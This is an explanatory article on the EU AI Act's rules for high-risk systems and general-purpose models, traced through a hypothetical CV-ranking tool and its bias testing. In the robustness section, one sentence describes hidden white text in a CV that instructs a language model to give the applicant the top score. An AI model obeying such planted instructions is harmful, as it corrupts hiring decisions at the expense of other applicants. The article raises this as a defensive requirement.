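# The EU AI Act: what it requires of high-risk systems and general-purpose models, and whether that is government supervision

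## What the AI Act is and what government supervision would mean

The EU AI Act, formally Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, is a European Union law on the sale and use of artificial intelligence. Because it is a regulation, it binds companies and public bodies in every member state without national parliaments having to write it into their own law. It entered into force on 1 August 2024, but most of its duties start later, in stages that now run to August 2028.

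The European Commission, which proposes EU laws, published the first draft of the Act in April 2021. The legal scholar Nathalie Smuha, in *Introductory Note to Regulation 2024/1689 of the Eur. Parl. & Council*, gives two motives for it. Existing law did not fully cover the harm AI can do to people's health, safety and rights, especially their rights to privacy and non-discrimination. The EU also feared that member states would each write their own AI rules, and that companies would then be unable to sell the same product across the single market. The European Parliament and the national governments took until June 2024 to agree on a text and sign it. After ChatGPT appeared in November 2022, the negotiators added duties for the makers of the models that such chatbots run on. The Act therefore has two tracks, an older one for AI systems and a newer one for models.

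### Who has duties, and from when

The current definitions appear in *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a marked-up copy of the Act by the law firm Osborne Clarke. A *provider* is whoever develops an AI system or model, or has it developed, and offers it under their own name, for money or for free. A *deployer* is a person or organisation that uses an AI system under their own authority, except for private purposes. In an example from the European Commission's FAQ *Scope and objectives*, the developer of a CV-screening tool is a provider, and a bank that uses it to screen applicants is a deployer. A bank that builds such a tool for its own use is both a provider and a deployer.

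Most of a provider's duties depend on *placing on the market*, which is the first time someone makes the system or model available in the EU. The Act treats a company's first use of a tool it built for itself in much the same way. Research and testing before either event fall largely outside the Act. An American or Chinese firm that offers its system in the EU has the same duties as a German one.

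Under the AI Act, a model is a component that becomes a system once someone adds other components, such as a user interface. A company can therefore be the provider of a model, of the chatbot it builds on that model, or of both, with separate duties for each.

### The levels of risk

The AI Act imposes more duties on AI systems when their use is riskier. These duties depend more on what the provider intends the system for than on the technology. For example, facial recognition software may carry no particular duties when it sorts holiday photographs, but many when the police use it to identify people.

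At the top are the uses that the Act bans outright. The European Commission's *AI Act*, an overview page, has nine of them:

- manipulating or deceiving people in a way that distorts their behaviour and is likely to cause significant harm;
- exploiting people's age, disability or social or economic situation to the same effect;
- social scoring, which means rating people over time on their behaviour or character, where the score leads to unjustified treatment or to bad treatment in an unrelated part of life;
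- predicting that someone will commit a crime solely from a profile or from personality traits;
- building facial recognition databases by scraping faces indiscriminately from the internet or CCTV;
- inferring people's emotions at work or in education, except for medical or safety reasons;
- sorting individuals by their biometric data to infer race, political opinions, union membership, religion or beliefs, sex life or sexual orientation;
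- live facial recognition, or similar remote identification, by the police in public places;
- generating realistic intimate or sexual material of an identifiable person without that person's explicit consent, or generating child sexual abuse material.

The qualifications in this list narrow the bans considerably. The police ban, for instance, has exceptions for finding missing people and victims of certain crimes, for averting an imminent threat to life or a terrorist attack, and for locating suspects in listed serious crimes. A member state that wants to allow these exceptions must pass a law, and a court or an independent administrative authority must authorise each use in advance. In an emergency the police may start first and apply within 24 hours, but if permission is refused they must stop at once and delete what they gathered. This is one of the few uses of AI for which the Act requires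 a public body's permission beforehand.

The last ban on the list is also the newest (strictly, it is two bans, which the Commission counts as one). A provider breaks it by offering a system intended to produce such material, or a general image generator that can foreseeably and repeatedly produce it and lacks adequate safeguards against doing so. A deployer breaks it only by using a system to produce such material. The maximum fine is €35 million or 7% of the company's worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher (Jarovsky 2026, *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today*).

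The Act's fullest requirements apply to *high-risk* systems, the category below the banned ones. Some are products that EU law already regulates, such as medical devices, lifts and toys, or safety parts of those products. Others have sensitive uses that the Act lists under eight headings: biometrics, critical infrastructure, education, employment, essential services, law enforcement, migration and border control, and justice and democratic processes. The list includes programs that rank job applicants and programs that decide who can get a loan.

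Other uses carry only duties of *transparency*. Providers of chatbots must ensure that people know they are dealing with a machine, unless this is obvious. Providers of systems that generate text, images, sound or video must mark the output in a form that other software can detect. Deployers must tell people when they expose them to emotion recognition or biometric categorisation, and must disclose deepfakes. They must also disclose AI-written text that they publish to inform the public, unless a human has reviewed it and somebody holds editorial responsibility for it. These duties can also apply to high-risk systems, in addition to their other obligations, so the usual picture of a pyramid with separate risk levels is slightly too simple.

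Everything else is free of such requirements. The European Commission's *Frequently Asked Questions* puts this remainder at 85% of AI systems, but the estimate dates from the preparation of the 2021 draft, before most people had used a chatbot, and today's share could well be different. All providers and deployers, including those of these systems, must still do something to support their staff's understanding of AI, although since 2026 the law no longer requires that understanding to reach any particular level.

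General-purpose models fall outside this scheme. These models, such as large language models, can do a wide range of tasks, and other companies can build them into many systems, so nobody can sort them by intended use. Their providers must document them, respect copyright law and publish a summary of the training content. Providers of the most capable models have further duties concerning *systemic risk*, the Act's term for large-scale risks that come with such capabilities. The Act presumes a model is in this class if its training took more than 10^25 floating-point operations (single steps of arithmetic).

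### A law on the pattern of product safety

Smuha describes the Act as product safety legislation "at heart", and the lawmakers more or less agreed. *Recital 9* (artificialintelligenceact.eu) ties the high-risk rules to the New Legislative Framework, the EU's common scheme for marketing products. (Recitals are the reasons that precede a law's articles.) The scheme already governs toys, lifts, pressure equipment and many other products.

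In outline, the law sets general requirements for a product, and technical standards fill in the details. Before sale, the maker checks the product against the requirements in a *conformity assessment*. For some products, an independent assessor called a *notified body* must take part. This is often a private firm that a member state has designated for the job. The maker then signs a declaration that the product conforms, puts the CE mark on it and sells it. National *market surveillance authorities* check products already on sale and can have bad ones corrected or withdrawn.

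The provider of a high-risk AI system signs a declaration that the system meets the requirements, and by signing takes legal responsibility for that claim. The provider keeps the declaration for ten years and gives authorities a copy if they ask, but doesn't submit it to an official for approval. The CE mark, which many people mistake for a government seal, is also the provider's own statement that the system meets the requirements.

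A manufacturer can test whether a lift carries a given load. Many of the uses on the high-risk list mainly threaten people's rights, as Smuha notes, and there is no comparable test for whether a hiring tool treats applicants fairly. A provider who declares conformity for such a tool therefore has to rely more on judgement than a lift manufacturer does.

### The timetable after the 2026 amendments

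The Act's dates changed in the summer of 2026. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), also called the Digital Omnibus on AI, took effect on 27 July, six days before the duties for listed high-risk uses would have begun. It postponed those duties by sixteen months and the duties for AI in regulated products by a year, because technical standards and national authorities were not ready. The dates in the European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act* are now these:

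| Date | What starts |
|---|---|
| 2 February 2025 | The first eight bans |
| 2 August 2025 | Duties for providers of general-purpose models |
| 2 August 2026 | Transparency duties; enforcement of the model duties and of the bans then in force |
| 2 December 2026 | The two new bans, on non-consensual intimate material and on child sexual abuse material |
| 2 December 2027 | Requirements for listed high-risk uses |
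| 2 August 2028 | Requirements for high-risk AI in regulated products |

Some older products were given extra time. Providers of generative systems on the market before August 2026 had until 2 December 2026 to start marking their output, and providers of models on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply. For newer models, the duties applied for a year before the Commission could enforce them. It has been able to do so through its AI Office since 2 August 2026.

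Besides moving dates, the amendments simplified registration for certain systems that a provider has judged not to be high-risk, left AI in machinery mostly to the separate law on machines, and put some AI systems, in addition to models, under the AI Office. The new bans were the main tightening. According to the law firm Lewis Silkin (2026), they came from the European Parliament during the negotiations and were not in the Commission's proposal. The firm also says the underlying high-risk obligations, such as risk management and documentation, did not change.

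As of December 2026, no provider has had to meet the high-risk requirements, so any judgement about how the state supervises high-risk systems has to rest on the text of the law and on experience with other products. For general-purpose models, there are only a few months of practice to examine.

### Human oversight and supervision by the state

The Act often refers to *human oversight*, by which it means oversight by people at the company or public body that uses the system, not by the government. A deployer of a high-risk system must assign the task to someone in its own organisation and make sure that person has what the task requires. At the bank in the earlier example, this might be a recruiter who watches how the tool ranks applicants and can set its ranking aside.

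*Supervision*, by contrast, means checking and correction by a public authority, either a national market surveillance authority or the AI Office. Each can exist without the other. A bank might put an excellent recruiter in charge of a screening tool that no official ever looks at, and an authority might inspect a system whose user pays no attention to it.

### Five questions for judging supervision

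Anthony Ogus's *Regulation: Legal Form and Economic Theory* (1994) orders the ways a state can control companies by how far the state intervenes. Duties to disclose information intervene least. Standards that a company must meet, with penalties if it doesn't, are in the middle. Prior approval, or licensing, intervenes most, because the company may not act until an agency agrees. Certification brings in an assessor who is neither the maker nor the state.

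John Braithwaite proposed another arrangement in the 1980s, called *enforced self-regulation*, and developed it with Ian Ayres in their 1992 book *Responsive Regulation*. Companies do most of the daily work in this scheme, under substantial public oversight. Each company writes its own rules, and a public agency approves them or sends them back. The company's own inspectors make sure that staff follow the rules, and the agency audits the inspectors. Breaking the company's rules is an offence under public law.

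These arrangements differ in who acts, when, and on what information. Five questions bring the differences out.

1. **Who decides whether the rules apply?** If a company classifies its own product, a generous answer can take the product out of the regime before any official has heard of it.
2. **Must an authority approve before sale?** This is the mark of licensing. A certificate from a private assessor is worth something, since somebody other than the maker has looked, but the state has still not given its consent.
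3. **What does the authority learn without asking?** It might receive registrations, regular reports or notices of accidents. An authority that sees only what it requests has to know what to request.
4. **Can it inspect on its own initiative?** The alternative is to wait for a complaint or for something to go wrong.
5. **Can it order changes and punish?** This includes taking a product off the market. It also matters whether the authority has the staff to use its powers, which the wording of a law won't reveal.

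The EU's supervision of new medicines is strict in every respect. If a company sells something as a food supplement and the national regulator thinks it is really a medicine, the regulator can classify it as one. Nobody may sell a medicine without a marketing authorisation. For many new drugs, experts at the European Medicines Agency assess the company's laboratory and clinical data, and the Commission then grants or refuses the authorisation. After that, the company must report suspected side effects and submit periodic safety reports without waiting for a request. Inspectors can visit its factories with or without notice. The authorities can demand new warnings, suspend or revoke the authorisation, have batches recalled and impose penalties. Most of the evidence still comes from trials that the company itself ran or paid for, so supervision can be strict without the state doing the testing.

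Supervision doesn't always require a licence, either. An ordinary café in the EU registers with the local food authority and doesn't need approval for its menu, but inspectors can arrive unannounced and close the kitchen. Most people would call that supervision. So a "no" to the second question doesn't settle the matter, and much then depends on the last three. If the authority also found out little on its own and rarely inspected, companies would in effect be judging themselves, and the state would learn of their mistakes mainly from the people harmed.

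## Deciding whether a system is high-risk

The provider decides whether its own system is high-risk, and no authority has to agree before the system goes on sale. A provider that correctly decides that its system is not high-risk avoids the Act's fullest requirements. The test in Article 6 covers AI in regulated products and a list of sensitive uses, with an exemption for systems that do only minor tasks.

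A hypothetical software firm with 1,000 staff and an annual turnover of €600 million sells a tool that ranks job applicants. The tool scores each applicant by comparing their CV with the job description, then shows recruiters a list with the highest scores at the top. A retailer uses it to hire shop staff. The software firm is the provider and the retailer is the deployer. The firm also sells a tool that only converts CVs into a standard layout.

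For both tools, the answer depends largely on the *intended purpose*, meaning the use that the provider describes in its instructions, advertising and technical documents. This gives the provider considerable but not complete control over the result. According to the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), excluding high-risk uses in the terms of service is not enough if the provider's examples or marketing promote them. If a provider presents a system as suitable for almost anything and doesn't consistently exclude high-risk uses, those uses count as intended too. Read literally, this would make many general chatbots high-risk unless their providers clearly exclude such uses in all their materials, since most chatbots can rank CVs.

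### AI in regulated products

Article 6(1) covers AI in products regulated by the laws listed in Annex I of the Act, such as lifts and medical devices. An AI system is high-risk under this rule if it is such a product, or a *safety component* of one, and the product law requires an independent body to assess the product before sale.

EU lawmakers changed the definition of a safety component in July 2026 because they thought the old one could make too many systems high-risk. The definition still covers any component with a safety function, but a component now has such a function only if the provider intends it to prevent or reduce risks to the health and safety of people or property. The amended Article 6, as shown in Osborne Clarke's marked-up copy, also excludes systems that serve only convenience, efficiency, user assistance and similar ends unrelated to safety. Such a system is still a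 safety component if its failure would endanger health and safety.

The European Commission made much the same distinction in its draft guidelines, two months before the amendments. For example, AI that adjusts the burner of a household gas appliance is a safety component if a fault could fill the house with carbon monoxide, even though its purpose is to save fuel. AI that only learns when a family likes the heating on is not, because a fault would mean a cold evening or a higher bill. The Commission also counts AI that controls the closing of lift doors as a safety component, but not AI that recommends music in a toy.

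Some product laws let a manufacturer assess its own product if it follows *harmonised standards*, which are technical standards that European standards bodies write at the Commission's request. The Commission still counts AI in these products as high-risk, so a manufacturer can't avoid the category by choosing self-assessment. But since the 2026 amendments, a product doesn't meet the independent assessment condition if it needs that assessment only for reasons unrelated to health and safety, such as radio interference.

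The European Union moved machinery to Section B of Annex I, which already covered cars and aircraft, so that it would be regulated mostly under its own law. AI in a factory robot can still be high-risk under Article 6(1), but few other articles of the AI Act apply to it directly. The Commission must instead add AI requirements to the EU's Machinery Regulation that give a consistent level of protection, and these should apply by 2 August 2028.

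The applicant-ranking tool is neither a regulated product nor part of one, so Article 6(1) doesn't apply to it.

### The listed uses

Under Article 6(2), a system is high-risk if its provider intends it for a use listed in Annex III. The annex covers eight areas, but only certain uses within each area count. Most of the examples below come from the European Commission's draft guidelines. Some of those in the last column are not listed in Annex III, and others are listed but qualify for the exemption.

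| Area | High-risk | Not high-risk |
|---|---|---|
| Biometrics | Searching CCTV footage for a known fugitive by gait | Comparing a traveller's face with the photo in their passport |
| Critical infrastructure | Monitoring water pressure to keep a supply network safe | A component used only for cybersecurity |
| Education | Deciding who gets into a university | Sorting applications by the school grade applied for |
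| Employment | Ranking job applicants | Helping a jobseeker tailor their own CV |
| Essential services | Scoring a person's creditworthiness | Scoring a company's creditworthiness |
| Law enforcement | Evaluating the reliability of evidence for the police | Money-laundering checks that an accounting firm runs to meet its own legal duties |
| Migration and border control | Helping officials examine asylum applications | Scanning visa files and sorting them into fixed folders |
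| Justice and democratic processes | Helping a judge interpret the law | Planning the logistics of a political campaign |

Public authorities control the list. The Commission can add a use within the eight areas if it is at least as risky as those already listed, and can remove a use that no longer poses significant risks. Adding a ninth area would require changing the law. Companies apply the list to their own systems.

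The employment heading covers recruitment and selection, including targeting job advertisements, filtering applications and evaluating candidates. It also covers the management of existing workers, such as promotion, dismissal and performance monitoring. The ranking tool belongs here, and the Commission uses a nearly identical one as an example of a high-risk system. Recruiters in that example may review or override the scores, but the Commission still classifies the system as high-risk because human involvement doesn't change what the provider built it for. The software firm therefore can't make its tool low-risk by telling the retailer that a person must take the final decision.

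### The exemption for minor tasks

Article 6(3) exempts a system with a listed use if it poses no significant risk of harm to people's health, safety or rights, for instance because it doesn't materially influence a decision. To claim the exemption, the provider must show that at least one of four grounds applies:

- The system performs a narrow procedural task. In recruitment, it might schedule interviews, or check with a bar association that an applicant really is a member.
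- It improves the result of work that a human has already finished, such as the wording of a text, without changing the outcome.
- It detects patterns in past human decisions, or departures from those patterns, and is not meant to replace or influence a human's finished assessment without proper human review. A company might use such a system to audit its old hiring decisions for bias.
- It does preparatory work for an assessment. Indexing documents is an example.

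A system needs to meet only one of the grounds to be exempt. In the European Commission's reading, the provider doesn't have to separately assess whether the system is risky, so an exempt system may still carry some risk. To compensate, the Commission wants everyone to interpret the grounds narrowly. For example, it would exempt software that sorts documents into fixed categories, but not software that labels them as more or less useful to the person making the decision, because those labels involve a judgement about what matters.

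The tool that reformats CVs should qualify for the exemption. The Commission mentions converting file formats as a preparatory task, and elsewhere treats a change of format as a narrow procedural task. The tool would lose the exemption if the firm added a feature that highlighted promising candidates. It would probably also lose it if the firm built it into the ranking tool, because the draft guidelines count AI components that together influence a decision as one system. The Commission applies the same rule to AI agents that work together, so a provider can't avoid the high-risk category by dividing a hiring process among many agents with small tasks.

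A system that profiles people can never use the exemption. EU data protection law defines *profiling* as the automated processing of personal data to evaluate something about a person, such as their performance at work, reliability or likely behaviour. The ranking tool profiles applicants, so it would stay high-risk even if the firm could argue that one of the four grounds applied.

The rule can also cover less obvious systems. In one of the Commission's examples, an employer uses an AI system to find departures from its usual hiring decisions. The system might otherwise be exempt, but it is high-risk because it profiles the recruiters who conduct the interviews by evaluating their personal characteristics. Grouping people by age, sex or height is not necessarily profiling if the system draws no conclusions about them. Providers and authorities will no doubt disagree about whether some systems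 only group people or also evaluate them.

### How an authority can overturn the provider's answer

A provider that claims the exemption must document its assessment before the system goes on sale. The European Commission expects the document to describe the system's intended purpose and explain why the system would otherwise be high-risk, which ground for exemption applies and why, and why the system doesn't profile anyone. The provider must also register the system in an EU database. It has to hand over the assessment only if a national authority asks for it.

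Under Article 6, a provider has these documentation and registration duties only if it accepts that its system has a listed use. A firm might, for example, sell a ranking tool as a "talent dashboard" and wrongly conclude that it has nothing to do with recruitment. The authority would still have its general powers over products on the market, but it would first have to find the tool without a database entry.

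When a provider claims the exemption, Article 80 allows a market surveillance authority to overrule it, subject to review by the courts. The authority must evaluate the classification if it has sufficient reason to think the system is high-risk. If it disagrees with the provider, it can require the provider to meet the high-risk requirements and take corrective action. It can also fine a provider that misclassified its system to avoid those requirements.

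On paper, this power resembles a medicines regulator's power to declare that a food supplement is really a medicine. But a market surveillance authority acts only after something has raised its suspicions, and by then the system may have been ranking applicants for months. How effective the power is will depend on how often officials read the database entries and ask for the assessments behind them. They have had no reason to do so yet, because these rules don't yet apply.

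### When a deployer or reseller becomes the provider

The company that built a system doesn't always remain responsible for it. Under Article 25, another company takes on the provider's duties if it does any of the following:

- puts its own name or trademark on a high-risk system that is already on the market;
- makes a *substantial modification* to a high-risk system, meaning a change that the original provider did not plan for in its conformity assessment and that affects compliance or alters the intended purpose;
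- changes the intended purpose of a system that was not high-risk, so that it becomes high-risk.

The retailer could do each of these without writing software from scratch. It might offer the ranking tool to its franchisees under its own brand, although a contract with the software firm could divide the duties differently. It might retrain the tool on its own hiring records, which could well be a substantial modification if the firm had not foreseen it. Or it might set up a general chatbot to score applicants, even though the chatbot's provider has clearly ruled out its use in recruitment. The last case is probably the easiest to fall into by accident, because a manager could do it in an afternoon.

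When responsibility passes to the retailer, the original firm is no longer the provider of that system, but it must still help the retailer. The European Union spelled out in the 2026 amendments that this includes providing sufficient technical documentation, disclosing known limitations and ways the system can fail, and giving access for testing. The firm owes none of this if it clearly specified that nobody should turn its system into a high-risk one. A retailer that ignored such a warning would have all the duties of a provider, but no right under this rule to the information it needed to fulfil them. That may deter careful companies from repurposing general tools, but it does less to protect applicants from a company that never noticed the warning.

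The European Commission is preparing separate guidelines on Article 25, which should say more about where these lines fall.

### How hard classification is in practice

In 2021 the Commission estimated that 5% to 15% of AI applications would be high-risk. In 2023 Germany's appliedAI, which helps companies adopt AI, tested the draft rules on 106 systems. *Risk Classification of AI Systems from a Practical Perspective* (2023) reports that 18% were high-risk, 42% were low-risk and 40% were unclear, so the high-risk share could have been anything from 18% to 58%. These systems were the first batch in the appliedAI Institute for Europe's *Risk Classification Database* (2024). The figures are now mainly of historical interest. The institute points out that the classifications took no account of the exemption in Article 6(3) and that most of the systems in its database come from industry.

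A larger study, the appliedAI Institute for Europe's *Risky Business or Safe Bets?*, followed in 2026. It was based on the final Act but completed before the draft guidelines came out. It covered 2,451 AI uses that 628 German startups described on their websites and in product materials. A language model helped classify the uses, and legal experts reviewed the results. The researchers could not classify 69 of the startups, but found that 142 of the other 559 (about 25%) had at least one high-risk use. They concluded that the Commission's estimate doesn't hold for German startups.

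The numbers don't fully support that conclusion. The Commission estimated the share of applications that would be high-risk, while the study classified companies by their riskiest use, and the average startup had about four uses. If each of the 142 startups had only one high-risk use, about 6% of all uses would be high-risk, which is within the Commission's range. If most of their uses were high-risk, the share would be well above that range. Whichever figure is right, the study does show that many small companies will have to deal with the high-risk rules.

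The researchers left 69 startups unclassified, often for lack of details about how a product worked or where customers would use it. A startup knows these details about its own product or can find them out, but an official looking at its website would often have to request documents before knowing whether the product might be high-risk.

Neither study tested how companies classify their own systems. Schnitzer, Hoeving and Zillner (2026) came closer in *Self-Service or Not?*, which tested an online tool with 78 employees of one large company. They built the tool to take users through the Act's tests as a series of questions. They watched 11 employees apply it to real projects, then let the other 67 use it alone while the software recorded how long they spent on each question and which help pages they opened. The employees had trouble with the legal definitions and the scope of the Act, and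 clear explanations and practical examples helped considerably. The study mainly examined where people struggle, so it doesn't give an error rate for self-classification. A firm working from the text of the Act alone would probably find the task harder than these participants did, because two legal experts had checked their tool.

The Commission's guidelines are supposed to supply such explanations and examples, but they are late. The Act required them by 2 February 2026, six months before the high-risk duties were then due to begin, but the Commission did not publish a draft until 19 May. This delay was an important reason the 2026 amendments moved so quickly, according to *European Commission delivers draft high-risk AI guidelines after delays*, an article by the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals. The consultation on the draft closed on 23 July, and the Commission planned to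 adopt a final version by the end of the year, as the compliance company Secure Privacy reported in *EU AI Act High-Risk Classification 2026* (2026). As of early December, it does not appear to have done so.

The final text will need changes because the draft still treats machinery as fully covered by the Act. Even the final text won't be binding. National authorities will probably start from the Commission's reading when they check a provider's classification, but only the Court of Justice of the European Union can settle what Article 6 means.

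## Meeting the requirements for a high-risk system

Once the software firm accepts that its ranking tool is high-risk, Articles 8 to 15 set requirements for the tool, and Article 17 sets requirements for the firm. Most of these requirements don't specify a level of performance. The data must be "sufficiently representative" and the accuracy "appropriate", but the Act gives no figure for either. The firm tests the tool and writes up the results, and an authority sees most of these results only if it asks for them.

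### Managing risk

Article 9 requires a *risk management system*, a process that the provider repeats for as long as the AI system exists. The provider lists the known and reasonably foreseeable risks to health, safety and fundamental rights. It estimates how likely and serious they are, both in normal use and in reasonably foreseeable misuse. It then takes measures against them, and revisits the list when it learns something new from customers' experience.

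One obvious risk of the ranking tool is that it scores women lower than equally good men. A foreseeable misuse is that a recruiter rejects everyone below fiftieth place without reading their CVs. The article covers only risks that the provider can reasonably reduce through design or technical information for customers, so the firm doesn't have to consider whether shops should rank people by software at all.

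The firm must first remove or reduce risks through design, as far as is technically feasible, then add controls for those it can't eliminate. It must also give customers information and, where appropriate, training. If the tool misjudges people with career breaks and the firm could fix the scoring, it must do so rather than just put a warning in the manual.

Before sale, the firm must test the tool against metrics and thresholds that it has defined in advance. Article 9(5), in Osborne Clarke's copy of the Act, requires that the risk that remains "is judged to be acceptable". The article doesn't specify who makes that judgment, but before the sale of a tool like this one, it is almost certainly the provider.

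### Testing the ranking tool for bias

Article 10 covers the data a provider uses to train and test a system. The data must be relevant, sufficiently representative of the people customers will use the system on, and as complete and free of errors as possible. The provider has to keep track of where the data came from, how people labelled it and what it is supposed to measure. It must also look for biases that could lead to discrimination and take appropriate measures to prevent and mitigate them.

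Suppose the firm tests its tool on 2,000 old applications for shop jobs, half from women and half from men. The tool shortlists 90 women and 150 men, so a woman is 60% as likely as a man to be shortlisted. If the tool selected both sexes at the same underlying rate, a gap this large would occur by chance in fewer than one in 10,000 tests. The firm has to find out what caused the gap.

The job description asks for two years of shop work, and suppose that 180 of the women and 300 of the men appear to have it. If everyone on the shortlist comes from this group, the results look like this:

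| | Women | Men |
|---|---|---|
| Applicants | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Applicants with the experience | 180 | 300 |
| Shortlisted | 90 | 150 |
| Shortlisted, as a share of all applicants | 9% | 15% |
| Shortlisted, as a share of experienced applicants | 50% | 50% |

The tool treats women much worse than men by one measure and the same by another. The firm could make it shortlist 120 women and 120 men, but then two thirds of the experienced women and only 40% of the experienced men would be shortlisted. No shortlist made up only of experienced applicants can close both gaps. The EU Agency for Fundamental Rights (FRA) encountered this problem in its interviews for *Assessing High-risk Artificial Intelligence* (2025). A user of a hiring system said it had picked a metric it could easily explain to non-technical people, but that ten other metrics could give ten different results.

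The firm should also check how the tool measures experience. If it counts only unbroken employment, it will miss women who worked for a year, took parental leave and then worked for another year. Suppose the firm corrects this and the tool now shortlists 130 women (13%) and 150 men (15%). That difference could easily be due to chance in a test of this size. The firm must then check that the correction hasn't made things worse for other groups, such as older or disabled applicants. One provider told FRA that removing bias on one ground can have unknown effects on others.

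The firm's records should show the metrics and thresholds it chose before the test, the original rates of 9% and 15%, the cause of the gap, the correction, the new results, and its reasons for accepting the gap that remains. The Act sets no numerical limit on that gap. American federal guidelines from 1978 generally treated a selection rate below four fifths of the highest group's rate as evidence of adverse impact. The tool would have failed that test at first, with a ratio of 60%, and passed it after the correction, with 87%. Under the AI Act, the firm could choose four fifths as its threshold, or a stricter or looser one, as long as it could defend the choice as appropriate for a hiring tool.

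### Using sensitive data to find bias

The firm can compare women and men fairly easily because sex is not among the *special categories* of personal data that EU law protects most strictly. Those categories include ethnic origin, religion, health and sexual orientation, and companies may not process such data unless an exception applies. This makes it hard to check whether a tool discriminates on those grounds. One provider told FRA that it used nationality as a stand-in for ethnicity, and admitted that it was not a very good one.

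Article 4a lets providers of high-risk systems use sensitive personal data, as an exception, to find and correct bias. A provider may do this only if other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, wouldn't be enough. It must pseudonymise and secure the sensitive data, restrict who can see it, keep it from other parties, and delete it once the bias is corrected or the retention period ends, whichever comes first. It must also record why it needed the data.

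The exception was originally in Article 10 and covered only these providers. In July 2026 the European Union extended it to deployers and to other AI systems and models, on the grounds that bias can arise there too. The lawmakers also wanted it to apply before the high-risk duties did, so that providers could start testing early. The retailer may therefore check the tool for ethnic bias among its own applicants, but Article 4a doesn't oblige it to.

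A provider that is allowed to use the data may still be unable to get it. As an expert pointed out to FRA, companies can't force people to disclose it. The rule against sharing the data may also make it harder for an outside auditor to repeat the provider's test.

### Records, instructions and security

**Technical documentation (Article 11).** Before sale, the provider must prepare a file that shows how the system meets the requirements, and must keep it up to date and available to authorities for ten years. Smaller companies may use a simplified form, but the software firm, with 1,000 staff, is too large to qualify.

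**Logs (Article 12).** The system must be able to record events automatically while it runs. The Act specifies what the log must contain only for remote biometric identification, where it must include the times of each use and the people who verified a match. For the ranking tool, a useful log would include the software version, the job description and every applicant's score. The firm and the retailer must each keep the logs they control for a suitable period of at least six months, so the logs may already be deleted if an applicant complains after a year.

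**Instructions (Article 13).** The firm must give the retailer clear instructions on what the tool is for, how accurate it is, what could make it less accurate or put people's rights at risk, and how to interpret the scores. The instructions must cover performance for particular groups "when appropriate". The firm initially decides when this is appropriate, but it would struggle to justify leaving out a difference in how well a hiring tool performs for men and women.

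**Accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity (Article 15).** The provider must state the tool's accuracy and how it measured it. Accuracy is hard to measure for a ranking tool. If the measure is agreement with past recruiters, a tool that copies their prejudices will score well. Predicting who does the job well is another possible measure, but results exist only for people who were hired. The tool must also cope with errors and resist manipulation, such as hidden white text in a CV that instructs a language model to give it the top score. If the tool keeps learning after sale, the provider must prevent or reduce feedback loops. For example, low scores for women could lead to fewer women being hired, and then to even lower scores.

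**Quality management (Article 17).** The firm needs written procedures for design, testing, data, incident reports and contact with authorities, and must set out which managers and staff are responsible for what. A small company can have simpler procedures, but its AI system must meet the same requirements.

### Who should decide which risk is acceptable

In the example, the firm itself decided that 13% against 15% was good enough. Laux, Wachter and Mittelstadt (2024) criticise the thinking behind this arrangement in *Trustworthy artificial intelligence and the European Union AI act*. They argue that the EU, which wants the Act to promote trustworthy AI, equates trustworthiness with acceptable risk. They reviewed research on trust in AI in the public sector, and in a 2022 version of the paper they called the equation inadequate. They warned that people might trust systems more or less than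 the systems deserve.

The Regulatory Review's *Is the Artificial Intelligence Act Trustworthy?* (2023) summarises the argument that trust also depends on whether people consider public institutions legitimate and whether they trust those who design and use the system. Laux and his co-authors objected that the draft Act left developers to assess risk, and they wanted more public participation. The final Article 9 still doesn't require the firm to consult job applicants.

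The usual reply is that no fixed threshold would fit every use. An error rate that is tolerable in a tool that ranks CVs might be disastrous in one that controls a water supply, and the shop example shows that even a single use can have several sensible measures that conflict. During the negotiations, the Commission wanted risks reduced "as far as possible", while the Parliament wanted them reduced to a reasonably acceptable level. A legal paper summarised by the Montreal AI Ethics Institute found the Parliament's approach more compatible with trustworthy AI at a proportionate cost. The final text combines elements of both approaches. It requires providers to reduce risks through design as far as technically feasible, but covers only risks that they can reasonably reduce.

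The reply is a convincing argument against setting one number for all AI, but a much weaker one for letting the seller choose the number. Lawmakers could set different thresholds for different uses, or require every hiring tool's provider to publish selection rates by sex and explain any large gap. Technical standards may fill in some of this. The European Trade Union Confederation's *AI standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2026) reports that a draft standard on AI risk management covers risks to fundamental rights as well as safety. But a standard can also specify how a company should reach its judgement while leaving the judgement to the company.

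A market surveillance authority can disagree with the provider's answer after the tool is sold. Courts decide whether a gap amounts to unlawful discrimination, and EU equality law already applies to hiring, whatever the provider's risk file contains. The retailer could lose a case over a tool whose remaining risk the provider had sincerely judged acceptable.

### What the deployer must do

The retailer has fewer duties than the firm. It must follow the instructions, monitor how the tool works and assign people to oversee it under Article 26. If it controls the input data, it must make sure the data is relevant and sufficiently representative. A vague job description could make the scores meaningless even if the software works.

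The retailer must also tell applicants that it is using a high-risk system to help make decisions about them. If it used the tool to choose staff for promotion, it would have to inform the affected workers and their representatives beforehand. Where data protection law requires the retailer to assess the effects on privacy and other rights, it must draw on the firm's instructions for the tool when doing so.

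Article 26 also gives authorities some information they haven't requested. If the retailer has reason to think that the tool presents a risk even when staff follow the instructions, it must stop using it and inform the firm (or its distributor) and the market surveillance authority without undue delay. It must report serious incidents immediately. But the retailer can report only the problems it notices, and a recruiter who sees only a list of high-scoring applicants may never learn that women are missing from it.

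Public bodies must check that a high-risk system is in the EU database before they use it. Police who use AI to identify a suspect from recorded footage usually need authorisation from a court or an administrative authority, in advance or within 48 hours, and must report each year on their use of such systems.

### The fundamental rights impact assessment

Article 27 also requires some deployers to assess a high-risk system's effects on people's rights before they first use it. This applies to public bodies, and to private companies that provide public services, when they use any system on the Annex III list except those for critical infrastructure. It also applies to anyone who uses AI to score people's creditworthiness or to assess risk and set prices in life and health insurance. The retailer doesn't need an assessment because it is none of these, but a city council that bought the same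 tool to hire librarians would need one.

The council would have to describe:

- the process in which it will use the tool;
- how long and how often it will use it;
- which groups of people the tool is likely to affect;
- the specific risks of harm to them;
- how staff will oversee the tool;
- what it will do if something goes wrong, including how people can complain.

For its fundamental rights impact assessment, a deployer can reuse an earlier assessment of a similar case, or one by the provider. Since the 2026 amendments, it can also refer to its data protection assessment or copy parts of it. This saves work, but could encourage deployers to consider only privacy instead of all fundamental rights.

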